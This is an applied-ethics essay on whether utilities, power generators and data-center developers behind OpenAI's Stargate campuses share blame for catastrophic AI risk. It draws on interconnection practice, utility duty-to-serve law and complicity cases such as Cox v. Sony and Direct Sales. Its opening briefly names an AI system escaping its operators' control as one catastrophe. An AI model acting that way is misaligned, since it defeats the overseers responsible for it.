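# The moral responsibility of electric utilities and data-center developers for frontier AI training

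## How a gigawatt training campus is powered and built

Electric utilities, power generators and data-center developers supply the electricity and buildings that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use to train their most capable AI models. This raises a question in applied ethics about whether these suppliers share the blame if a model causes a catastrophe, or if training it exposes the public to a serious risk of one. Catastrophe here means harm on a very large scale, for instance from a biological weapon that a model helped someone make, an attack on the computers that run essential services, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. No published work appears to address this question for power companies and builders. A good deal of writing on accomplices, suppliers and business ethics bears on it, but applying that writing requires knowing what the suppliers do.

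### Gigawatts, training and inference

A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. A nuclear power plant produces about that much, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts of electricity on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives a forecast of about 11 gigawatts for New York City's hour of highest demand. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements.

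Two power figures circulate for most sites. IT power is the most that the computing hardware alone can draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and other loads, and is typically about 1.3 times as large, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Both figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. About four in five IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By these rough estimates, two American sites already exceed a gigawatt of IT power: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

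The chips on such a campus do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. Inference is the use of a finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. The same hardware can do both, and the first two buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, do both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Epoch AI also cautions that a data center's full capacity may not go to a single training run.

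A company that powers a campus powers some training and a great deal else, which complicates the moral question. Abilene, at least, has a definite link to one model. Oracle said in November 2026 that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle was reassuring investors at the time and gave no figure for how much of the campus the training occupied.

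### The kinds of supplier

A utility, such as DTE Energy in Michigan or Georgia Power, delivers electricity to customers in a set territory under public regulation. It usually has a duty to serve, a legal obligation to supply those customers on equal terms, so it cannot choose which of them to supply. A merchant generator owns power plants and sells their output by contract or at market prices. It has no territory it must serve and is much freer to turn a buyer away.

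Equipment makers sell the turbines, engines, fuel cells and transformers. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, is the chosen supplier for a large OpenAI site in New Mexico. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists the engine maker INNIO and the on-site power company VoltaGrid among the partners at a site in Texas.

A data-center developer secures land and power, hires contractors to build the data center, and often owns, leases or runs it afterwards. More than 4,000 workers were on the job at the New Mexico site in October 2026, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

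One company may fill several of these roles. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is to build and operate a campus for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, and provide its power infrastructure. OpenAI and SoftBank are each investing $500 million in SB Energy (Oladimeji, 2026, *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center*), so OpenAI is both a customer of SB Energy and an investor in it. In Georgia, OpenAI is designing and developing a campus itself, without an independent developer.

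### Abilene, from the land to the model

Abilene is the flagship of Stargate, the $500 billion data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The site was first planned as a cryptocurrency mine, and the developers changed and enlarged their designs after ChatGPT started the AI boom, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

Lancium, a Texas company at the bottom of the chain, only finds the land and provides the power infrastructure. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, reported that Lancium had secured $600 million to move ahead with the first 1.2 gigawatts and had built two very large substations, which reduce the voltage from high-voltage lines to a level a campus can use.

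Crusoe develops the data centers on Lancium's campus through a $15 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. According to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*, work began on the first two buildings in June 2024 and on the other six in March 2025. Oracle owns the chips in the buildings, and OpenAI uses them.

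Crusoe (2026) says that it built and energized the first two buildings, of 100 megawatts each, in under a year. Full operation took longer. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began at the end of May 2024, the first Nvidia racks arrived in June 2025, and the first building became fully operational in late September 2025, about sixteen months after clearing began. The second followed in December, and two more by about May 2026.

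On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the customer, OpenAI, now had six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around November 1. That would bring the campus to 824 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 1.2 gigawatts for the whole facility, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. However, Epoch inferred the November date from how long an earlier building took, and Oracle was still describing the campus as nearly complete on November 20, so 618 megawatts is the safer figure for what OpenAI has.

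Lancium's $600 million is about 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost, though Lancium may have spent more. A supplier's share of the cost is a poor measure of how much the project depends on that supplier, since the chips cannot run without the substations.

The electricity comes mainly from the regional grid, which includes nearby wind farms. There is also a 350-megawatt gas plant on the site. Oracle has described it as a backup, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a visit in 2025 that "we're burning gas to run this data center", and Epoch AI in April 2026 described the supply as a mix of the two. (Microsoft has since taken the land next door for a campus with its own 900-megawatt plant, after OpenAI decided not to expand there.)

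### Connecting to the grid

Interconnection is the process of joining a large user to the grid. The developer or the AI company first applies to the utility, specifying a location, an amount of power and a date. Engineers then study whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants can handle the new load without making supply less reliable for other customers, and what the utility would have to add. Next, the two sides agree on terms, either under a large-load tariff, which is a set of approved conditions for very big customers, or in a separate contract. The terms settle who pays for the new equipment and how quickly the power arrives. A state commission may have to review them. The utility then builds what is missing and supplies the power, often in stages.

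In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* announced that the company was contracting with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts to supply Project Camellia, its campus in Georgia. The power is due to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. Under Georgia's rules for large data centers, the staff of the Public Service Commission reviewed the agreement and did not object. CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center* noted that the commissioners held no public vote. OpenAI pays the full cost of the infrastructure the campus needs. It also lets Georgia Power cut the campus's electricity use by up to 1,000 megawatts, nearly a third of the full amount, when demand on the grid is high.

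DTE Energy plans to serve a campus of more than a gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan, using spare capacity on its existing transmission system. The project will pay for new battery storage, and the developers needed the state commission's approval before they could start building, TechInformed reported. The campus's schedule still depends on the utility. DTE is due to provide the maximum load in December 2027, but that date can slip by a year, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* estimates that the site won't be fully operational until the end of 2028.

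Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, told Robb that the transmission system is at capacity in many areas. He sells a solution to this problem, but developers' behavior is consistent with his claim, as several have decided not to wait for the grid.

### Generating power on the site

On-site power is generated at the campus and supplied to it without passing through the public grid. The developer chooses a type of generator and orders more than the campus needs, to cover breakdowns and repairs. It has to arrange fuel, which for gas usually means a pipeline, and get a permit for the plant's air emissions. Then it builds the plant and the local network that connects it to the data halls, which together are called a microgrid. Most developers also want a backup source in case the microgrid fails.

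STACK Infrastructure is developing Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, for Oracle and OpenAI. The original design had gas turbines and diesel generators. In June 2026, Oracle applied to replace them with Bloom's fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*). The plan provides for up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells to support 1.75 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

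When Oracle gave reporters a tour in October 2026, the data halls were nearly complete, but the microgrid site held only a truck with a sample of Bloom's equipment. An Oracle executive estimated that the campus will need 7,000 fuel cells. Construction of the power plant could not begin without a state air permit, and KRWG reported that the permit's public hearing had been moved from September to December 7 and could be delayed again. Over the summer, opponents had won a temporary stay from the state's Supreme Court, and new modeling requested by agency staff had then doubled the predicted concentrations of pollutants. New Mexico also refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. The state's attorney general told the federal energy regulator that its review had been inadequate, while a dozen other states urged the regulator to hurry.

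Meanwhile the developers were negotiating with the local utility, El Paso Electric, for backup power. The project was meant to do without the grid, but it may still need a utility, and avoiding the wait for a grid connection has made it dependent on a state agency, a federal commission and a gas pipeline. By contrast, Oracle says its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which also relies on on-site gas generation, has all its permits.

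### Where the Stargate sites get their power

Epoch AI surveyed seven American Stargate sites in April 2026. The sizes below are its figures for total planned facility power, and the last column gives the latest news on each site.

| Site | Developer | Main source of power | Planned size | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, on Lancium's campus | Grid, with gas on site | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings in OpenAI's hands by September 2026, the last two probably since |
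| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Gas on site | 2.0 GW | All permits in hand; first chips due within weeks (November) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Gas fuel cells on site | 2.2 GW | Buildings near completion, no power (October) |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Mostly new generation by the developer, type unknown | 1.2 GW | First building in steel and partly roofed (March) |
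| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Grid | 1.3 GW | Two buildings about half roofed (July) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Grid (DTE Energy) | 1.4 GW | Groundwork on first building (March) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Probably grid | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, no large data center visible (February) |

Three Stargate campuses rely on the grid, three rely mainly on their own generation, and Abilene uses both. On-site plants account for 5.4 of the roughly 9.6 gigawatts planned, so more than half of Stargate's planned capacity does not depend on a regulated utility. The duty to serve matters a good deal to what a utility may refuse, but it does not bind a company that builds a private plant for one customer.

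The completion dates are uncertain. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projected that the first building would be operating in August 2027, which looks late now that Oracle expects the racks within weeks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* assumes completion at the end of 2028, partly because comparable sites have taken a median of two to two and a half years to reach a gigawatt after land clearing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* gives the same date for Port Washington, based on an environmental filing.

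Besides the Georgia campus, OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease a campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy for twenty years, beginning with 4.25 gigawatts. Press reports put its eventual size at 8 or 10 gigawatts. Its main source of power will be a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that the United States government owns and Japan finances, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*.

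### What suppliers answer for now, and complicity

People already hold these companies to account for other things, such as household bills, water use and air pollution. Georgia Power defends its contract with OpenAI by projecting that revenue from large customers, including OpenAI, could save a typical family $180 a year from 2029. OpenAI promises a closed-loop water system in Georgia and a yearly independent audit of its commitments there. In New Mexico, the dispute over Project Jupiter is largely about air pollution, and Oracle has offered to offset costs for El Paso Electric's customers.

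Teaching in business ethics has a similar focus. *Great Lakes Energy*, a case by Wilson, Di Capua and Narmi for students at the University of Notre Dame, describes an executive at a fictional utility whose new boss wants her to recommend serving a large AI data center. She objects because it would delay the closing of coal plants and hurt the vulnerable residents of a small rural town. The teaching notes cover grid reliability, prices, regulation, reputation and legal liability. AI itself appears in the discussion as the data center's major benefit. The executive does not worry that the models might be dangerous, or that the utility might then bear some responsibility.

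That missing worry is the issue here. Philosophers discuss it using the idea of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Suppose a man who has been drinking all evening asks a friend for her car, and she hands him the keys. He is the principal, the one who does the act, and she is a contributor. Her fault doesn't reduce his, but most people would say that she also did wrong, even if he got home without hitting anyone, because she helped him put other people on the road at risk.

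The filling station that sold her the fuel that morning contributed too, because the car would not have moved without it. Hardly anyone would blame the station, since it sells the same fuel to every driver and nobody there knew who would be driving that night. The friend knew, and she could have kept the keys. But if three other cars had been standing outside with the keys in them, her refusal might have prevented nothing, and people disagree about whether that would excuse her. If the man had staggered up to the pump himself and the attendant had served him, the station's responsibility would begin to look more like the friend's.

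In a training campus, the AI laboratory is the principal, and Lancium, Crusoe and Georgia Power are contributors. Oracle is also a contributor, but it is closer to the training because it owns the chips. It is hard to tell at a glance whether these companies are more like the filling station or the friend. Electricity is the same whoever buys it, but a contract to supply 3.2 gigawatts to one named customer over several years, with equipment built for the purpose, is very different from a sale at the pump. The comparison also assumes that the principal is doing something wrong, as everyone agrees a drunk driver is. That is disputed for frontier AI training, which is legal and which governments encourage, and well-informed people differ widely on how dangerous it is.

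## The view that electricity and buildings are ordinary services

The most lenient answer treats power companies and builders like the filling station in the drunk-driving example. On this view, they sell things that every business needs, and the customer is responsible for how those things are used. The companies are responsible for a gas plant's exhaust or for higher household bills, because they cause those themselves, but they have no special responsibility for the models that a laboratory trains. One has to piece this argument together from utility law, the law on suppliers and everyday moral judgment. CoBank, which lends to electric cooperatives, comes close to it when it says that cooperatives take on large loads mainly because they are committed to serving every member.

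### The duty to serve

A regulated utility has a defense that other suppliers lack, because the law may require it to serve a customer it would rather refuse. Rossi (1998), in *The Common Law "Duty to Serve" and Protection of Consumers*, traced this duty to English common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. The medieval mill is an early example. Villagers needed a mill to make bread and beer, and building one took the lord of the manor's money. They had to bring their grain to his mill, which gave him a return on his investment but also made them dependent on him. Judges came to require the holders of such monopolies to serve everyone who asked.

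In about 1670 the English judge Matthew Hale wrote that the owner of a private wharf could charge whatever he and his customers agreed on. But if every ship had to use one wharf, because the king had licensed no other or because nobody had yet built another, that wharf was "affected with a public interest" and its owner could charge only a reasonable price.

American courts applied the idea to railroads in the nineteenth century. Standard Oil demanded that railroads carry its oil for ten cents a barrel while charging other shippers thirty-five, and threatened to withdraw all its business if they refused. State courts responded to such abuses by insisting on equal terms. A Maine court held in 1869 that the definition of a common carrier, a business that transports goods for the public, implies "indifference as to whom they may serve". By the end of the century courts had extended the duty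 to telephone, gas and water companies. In 1901 the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a gas company to let a new customer connect, although the company claimed it did not have enough gas for its existing customers.

In the twentieth century, state commissions took over most of the enforcement, and the duty to serve became part of a bargain. According to *The Traditional Utility Monopoly*, a treatise chapter, the utility receives the sole right to sell electricity in its territory. In exchange, it must serve all customers there "without undue discrimination" and consent to reasonable regulation. Every state now has a statute on the duty, according to Jermyn and Zimmerman (2025) in *Utilities' Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification*. The duty requires a utility to connect new customers, give them adequate service and continue serving them.

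A utility may still treat customers differently for a good reason. It can put a steel mill and a house in different rate classes, and a large-load tariff applies the same principle to a data center. It can usually refuse to build lines outside its territory, to connect one remote customer at a cost far out of proportion to the income, or to take on a customer at the expense of existing ones. A low profit is a weak reason to refuse service. In 1917 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that a New York gas company extend its mains to a growing community in Queens, where the company expected a return of only two and a quarter percent. The Court said that such companies "may not pick and choose". Rossi adds that a customer can overcome an objection about cost by contributing in advance, as OpenAI has promised to do for its campus in Georgia.

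These grounds for refusal concern cost, capacity or geography, not what the customer means to do with the power, and there is a moral case for keeping it that way. Nearly everything people do requires electricity, so a company that could withhold it from customers it disapproved of could stop newspapers, clinics, churches and political parties from operating. Those customers could not turn to a competitor, because the state has given the utility a monopoly, and they could not vote the executives out. Officials who lacked the legal authority to close an unpopular business might pressure the utility to cut off its electricity. Running a utility also does not equip its managers to judge whether a language model is dangerous.

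The old cases support this reasoning only in part. The railroads were favoring some shippers for money, and nobody accused them of refusing others on grounds of conscience. The duty to serve was also never absolute, because it had an exception for danger. According to EBSCO's *Common carriers*, the US Supreme Court found good cause in *Parrot v. Wells Fargo* (1872) to excuse a carrier from the duty when the cargo was dangerous. That exception does not easily apply to electricity, because dangerous cargo threatens the carrier's own staff and other people's goods along the way, while the current that reaches a training campus is as safe as any other.

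Lawyers are again debating the limits of utilities' duty to serve. Payne argued in *Unservice* (2022) that the duty must change in light of climate change, which would make harm to outsiders a reason for revising it. Klass and Owen observe in *Allocating Electricity* (2026) that data centers have given people a reason to question whether utilities can keep serving everyone now that new power plants are hard to build. Wiseman and McHale (2026) write that demand from data centers also strains the ban on undue discrimination and raises the question of which large customers should have priority. The last two articles describe pressure from cost and shortage, which could lead to a queue for electricity without giving utilities authority to judge what the electricity is for.

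### Lawful use and free choice

Two further arguments would protect a supplier even if it had no duty to serve. One is that its products are put to lawful use. Electricity and concrete have many harmless uses, and so does a finished data-center campus, which may spend much of its time running models that people use for help with recipes and tax forms. Training frontier models is also legal. A company that sells a legal product for a legal purpose can reasonably leave it to legislators to decide which purposes are too dangerous, since they can hold hearings, call experts and bind every company at once. If a supplier sets a stricter limit, it imposes its private opinion on its customers.

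Acting legally does not make a company blameless, since many legal acts are wrong and the law often responds late to new dangers. The argument from legality is more convincing if legislators have considered the danger and decided to accept it than if they have not yet considered it.

The argument from free choice is that other people's decisions stand between the supplier and the harm. Suppose a model trained at Abilene helps someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI chose the training data, the safety tests and the release date, and someone else chose to make the weapon. Lawyers speak of an intervening act when a later event, such as another person's free and informed choice, relieves whoever acted earlier of responsibility for the result. People make a similar moral judgment when they blame an arsonist and not the shop that sold him matches. The electricity also had no influence on these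 choices, since the same current could have trained a safer model or a more dangerous one.

Free choice cannot be a complete defense, though. The friend who hands over her car keys does wrong even though the drinker decides for himself to drive, because she knows that he is about to do it. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). A film company had made a film of *Ben Hur* without permission and sold it to dealers, and the copyright was infringed when theater owners chose to show it. The Court held the film company liable because it had advertised the film for exactly that use. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, quotes a caveat from the ruling, which referred to earlier cases about liquor sellers: "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans did not make the seller responsible.

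### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the Supreme Court applied that caveat to Cox Communications, which sells internet access, a service that, like electricity, reaches millions of homes for a monthly payment. Over two years Cox received at least 163,148 notices that someone on a particular connection was sharing music illegally, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Cox had a thirteen-step procedure that began with polite requests and ended in disconnection. Ochoa reports that in those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. As evidence of Cox's attitude, Sony Music and the other record companies that sued it cited a compliance manager who had told his team to "F the DMCA" (the Digital Millennium Copyright Act), according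 to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*.

A jury ordered Cox to pay the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court rejected one ground for liability because Cox earned the same flat fee whatever its subscribers did online. It upheld another, reasoning that Cox had knowingly kept serving repeat infringers to avoid losing revenue. The Supreme Court reversed on the second ground, and all nine justices agreed on the result.

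Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A court can find that intent only if the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough. Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings and closing some accounts, and internet service has many lawful uses.

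Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would also have let courts hold a company liable for aiding and abetting, under general tort principles. Aiding and abetting requires an intention to help the wrong succeed, but a court can sometimes infer that intention if the company went ahead knowing that the harmful result was certain or substantially certain. Cox was not liable under this test because it knew too little. Each notice identified a connection, which a whole family or a neighbor with the password might be using. Some of Cox's customers were hospitals, university residences and smaller internet companies with thousands of users. Sotomayor warned that under the majority's rule, internet providers face no realistic prospect of liability, whatever they know about their users.

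Laura Heymann, a law professor who co-wrote a brief in the case, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) that one could tell the same story about the electric company, which also makes infringement possible. If knowledge and a real contribution were enough for liability, a power company that received Sony's notices might have to cut off the household's electricity. She thought the Court reached the right result on the facts but criticized it for explaining its rule so thinly.

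The suppliers of a training campus would probably pass Thomas's test. Nobody has shown that they encourage laboratories to build dangerous models, and a campus can do much useful work, so it is not "tailored" to a wrong in the Court's sense, even if engineers designed every part of it for AI. Sotomayor's test would be harder to pass, because a campus usually has one known customer, while Cox had millions of subscribers it could not tell apart. The suppliers could still answer that a catastrophe is far from substantially certain.

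### What a copyright ruling can show

The Court was interpreting a statute that does not mention liability for other people's infringements, and it was reluctant to go beyond its own precedents. Congress could change the rule by amending the Copyright Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Trademark law has a different rule. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a company is responsible if it continues to supply its product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that this standard is almost identical to the one the Court has now rejected for copyright, and that its future is uncertain. Because the law can apply opposite rules to a supplier of counterfeiters and a supplier of music pirates, neither rule can be a direct statement of what morality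 requires.

A company may also escape liability and still deserve blame. The ABA Journal reported that after the decision, the head of the record industry's association repeated that Cox had "knowingly facilitated theft". Someone could accept Thomas's whole opinion and still agree with that charge, because courts have reasons for a narrow rule that have little to do with blame. Ochoa says that losing internet access is too heavy a penalty for sharing songs. It would also fall on everyone in the house. The harm on the other side was lost music revenue, and a society can tolerate a good deal of that to keep people connected. It doesn't follow that it should tolerate a risk of mass death for the same reason.

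Ochoa also criticizes the majority for treating the maker of a video recorder and the provider of a service alike. The maker has no further involvement after the sale, whereas the provider has a continuing relationship with the user and can learn things during it. A power company is in the provider's position. It supplies a campus every hour for years, so a defense based on what it knew when it signed the contract may not hold for the contract's full term.

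The case does give the lenient view some support. A rule that holds general suppliers responsible for misuse they know about forces them to police their customers, investigating them and punishing some on thin evidence. Cox made this point when it said that internet providers are "not copyright police". Electric companies would face the same problem if they had to investigate what their customers do, and the problem is moral as well as legal. It is greatest for companies that serve the general public, because a company that builds for a single laboratory has only one customer to investigate.

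### Suppliers that are free to refuse

The duty to serve protects only some of the companies. Rossi points out that private businesses may generally refuse to deal with a customer, and that utilities are the exception because of their monopolies. For a competitive electricity market, he proposed limiting the duty at first to the utilities that run the local distribution lines. Yaffe (1988), in *The Requirement to Provide Wholesale Service Under the Federal Power Act*, defended an obligation to sell power wholesale that federal regulators had imposed without a specific statutory requirement, but that obligation also applied to regulated utilities. A merchant generator that signs a contract with a campus has chosen its customer, as have Crusoe, Vantage and STACK, their construction contractors, and the owners of on-site plants.

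A wider theory of the duty to serve would not help developers much. Joseph Singer, a legal scholar whose work Rossi discusses, argued that the common law once obliged every business open to the public to serve the public, but a developer that builds a campus to order for one tenant is not open to the public in the way an inn or a shop is.

A utility's own responsibility depends largely on whether its duty to serve is an excuse or a justification. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has an excuse, because she does something bad but is not to blame for it. A firefighter who breaks down a door has a justification, because breaking it was the right thing to do. If the duty to serve is only an excuse, the utility still contributes to whatever the laboratory does, and it has reason to do what it can short of refusing service, such as warning its regulator or asking legislators to change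 the law. The excuse also covers only what the law requires, so it does not extend to courting an AI company and promoting the deal. Georgia Power's projections of savings for families suggest that it is not acting under compulsion.

Defenders of the lenient view would reply that the duty to serve everyone is a justification. It exists because people need protection from monopolies, and a utility that honors it does something good, much as a lawyer does by defending a guilty client, even if both are glad of the money. This argument is persuasive for the general practice of serving everyone, but less persuasive for every instance. Even a good rule can have exceptions, such as the one for dangerous cargo, and the judges did not have a gigawatt for a frontier training run in mind.

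For developers and generators, the defenders would argue that the customer's use is lawful and freely chosen. A filling station may turn a driver away, but its freedom to refuse does not make it responsible for where he goes. They could also object to giving suppliers a duty to judge their customers. If a supplier could stop a training run by refusing, it has the kind of power over a customer that the common law set out to restrain. Hale's rule covered even a wharf that was the only one because the port was new. If the laboratory could go to another supplier, refusing would achieve nothing. On this reasoning, a supplier should have less discretion when supply is scarce, so it would be odd to blame it more.

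The dilemma is a good reason to be wary of letting private companies decide which models may exist, but a weaker reason to free them from blame. The rule about mills protected villagers who would otherwise have gone without bread, and a laboratory that can pay for its own power plant is not in their position. Nobody loses electricity if a developer declines to build it another campus. Developers and private generators also have no legal duty to serve, however scarce their services have become. They already choose customers by price and by who is likely to pay, so they cannot claim the indifference that the Maine court expected of a carrier, and they need some other reason for ignoring the danger of a customer's project.

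## The view that scarce, custom supply makes a company a participant

People who think suppliers share responsibility can contrast them with a filling station that sells fuel to a drunk driver. The station can say that its fuel is plentiful, that it suits any car, and that nobody there knew the driver had been drinking. A company that spends years preparing a gigawatt campus for one laboratory has trouble claiming any of this, so on this view it takes part in what the laboratory does there. The argument is a reconstruction, but its parts appear in court cases about bootleggers, a drug wholesaler and a telephone answering service.

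### The argument in steps

1. The seller of a generic input is not responsible for what a buyer does with it, because the input is plentiful, it serves any use, and the seller does not know the use.
2. Power and sites for a gigawatt campus are scarce, so a laboratory that lost its supplier could not soon replace it.
3. The supplier shapes the power supply and the buildings to the needs of frontier training.
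4. The supplier knows what the campus is for, and the laboratory does wrong by training models there that expose the public to a serious risk of catastrophe.
5. The supplier could have refused the work or attached conditions to it.
6. A company shares responsibility for a wrong if it knowingly makes a tailored contribution that is essential to it, meaning that the wrong would not otherwise have happened at that time or scale, and if it could have done otherwise.
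7. The suppliers of such a campus therefore share responsibility for the risk that the laboratory creates, and for the catastrophe if one happens.

Premise 2 depends on whether electricity is the main constraint on frontier training and whether a laboratory can find another supplier. Premise 3 depends on how much of a campus would suit another large customer equally well. Defending premise 4 requires showing that the training is wrong and that suppliers know enough about it. Premise 5 depends on what contracts, tariffs and the duty to serve allow a supplier to refuse, require or stop.

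Premise 6 is a moral claim that people could reject for different reasons. They might doubt that being hard to replace makes a contributor more responsible. They might also think a company has met its obligations once it has checked its customer carefully, or once public officials have approved the project.

The argument needs premise 6, because premise 1 only describes when a seller is not to blame. A supplier without an excuse may still be blameless, just as a man without an alibi may be innocent. It is also unclear how many of the three excuses must fail before a supplier is to blame. An attendant who serves a staggering driver has lost only the excuse of ignorance, but most people would still blame him. Courts have been more reluctant than most people to blame a seller for what he knows.

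### Sugar, morphine and telephone calls

In the late 1930s, bootleggers ran twenty-two illegal stills around Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged dozens of people with conspiracy, including five dealers who had sold sugar, yeast or cans that ended up at the stills. The evidence against the dealers was thin. Some had talked with distillers or visited a restaurant where distillers ate, and one grocer had refused a distiller credit, saying "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." A jury convicted all five, but an appeals court reversed the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). It held that a seller who knows that the buyer will use the goods for illegal distilling does not thereby join a conspiracy that the seller knows nothing about.

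*Falcone* gives suppliers only limited protection. Prosecutors had charged the dealers with conspiracy, which requires an agreement, and not with aiding the distilling itself. The Court also declined to say whether the dealers would have been guilty if they had known about the conspiracy. In a later case, *United States v. Mule*, the judges held that a jury could convict defendants who had sold sugar and yeast but had also helped with fittings for a still's coil and taken some of the alcohol.

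Three years after *Falcone*, in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supplier, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. One of its customers, Dr. John Tate, practiced in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and was selling morphine to addicts and dealers. According to the testimony, an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. In a little over two years Tate ordered 79,000 tablets of twice that strength, and by late 1939 he was receiving enough to give 400 average doses every day.

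The company had encouraged Tate. It offered half-price discounts on narcotics and listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, while many competitors sold no more than 100 at a time. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. It dropped the largest lots but kept selling the smaller ones at a discount. It once sent Tate 1,000 tablets and used a red sticker to suggest that he plan ahead and take advantage of its prices.

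Justice Wiley Rutledge distinguished the case from *Falcone* by the kind of goods sold. Anyone may sell sugar, but the law restricts morphine because it is dangerous. He compared this to the difference between hunting rifles and machine guns. A seller can tell from a very large order for a restricted drug that the buyer is distributing it illegally. Discounts and advertising attract new lawful customers for sugar, but for morphine they mostly create addicts. Direct Sales not only knew about Tate's business but gave it "informed and interested cooperation". It had a "stake in the venture" because it knew that its profits from him could come only through his illegal sales.

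On this reasoning, electricity is an ordinary good like the sugar, and a utility that advertises for large customers is doing what sugar merchants do. Rutledge wrote that quantity sales and high-pressure selling might settle the matter for a restricted drug, but would be innocent or at most suspicious for ordinary goods.

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal drew these cases together. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that several of his customers were prostitutes. He had been a client of one of them, who was paying for 500 calls a month. He told the police that he tolerated such customers "as long as they pay their bills". Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution.

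Judge Macklin Fleming's opinion required both knowledge of the crime and an intention to further it. Without direct evidence of intention, such as advice to the customer on how to break the law, a court may infer it from three signs. The supplier may have a stake in the venture, as an English landlord did when he rented a room to a prostitute for a few hours a night at a grossly inflated rent. The goods may have no legitimate use, like marked cards, or a wire service whose racing news only bookmakers needed. Or the volume may be far out of proportion to any lawful demand, as with Tate's morphine, or sales for illegal use may make up a high proportion of the seller's business. The court let Lauria go because he had charged normal prices for a service that nurses and photographic models also used, and prosecutors showed no unusual volume.

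No supplier's guilt or innocence in these cases depended on how hard it was to replace. Tate could have ordered from any of more than 1,350 wholesalers, but that did not help Direct Sales. Lauria complained that a competitor had 60 or 70 prostitutes on its board while he had only nine or ten, but the court did not rely on that when it released him. Defending premise 2 as morally important therefore requires support from outside these cases. They are more useful on the supplier's knowledge, its interest in the project, and how closely its goods were suited to the wrongdoing.

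### A stake in the venture

Southern Company, the parent of Georgia Power, shows how much a utility can gain from data centers. In August 2026 it had contracts to serve 17 gigawatts of large load, according to Lutz's *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (2026). OpenAI's Georgia campus accounts for 3.2 gigawatts of that. Zacks Equity Research's *SO Q3 Earnings Beat on Data Center Demand, Outlook Raised* (2026) reported that by November the total was 21 gigawatts across 33 projects, with more than 16 gigawatts already under construction and more than 75 gigawatts of prospects. Twenty-one gigawatts is nearly twice New York City's forecast peak demand.

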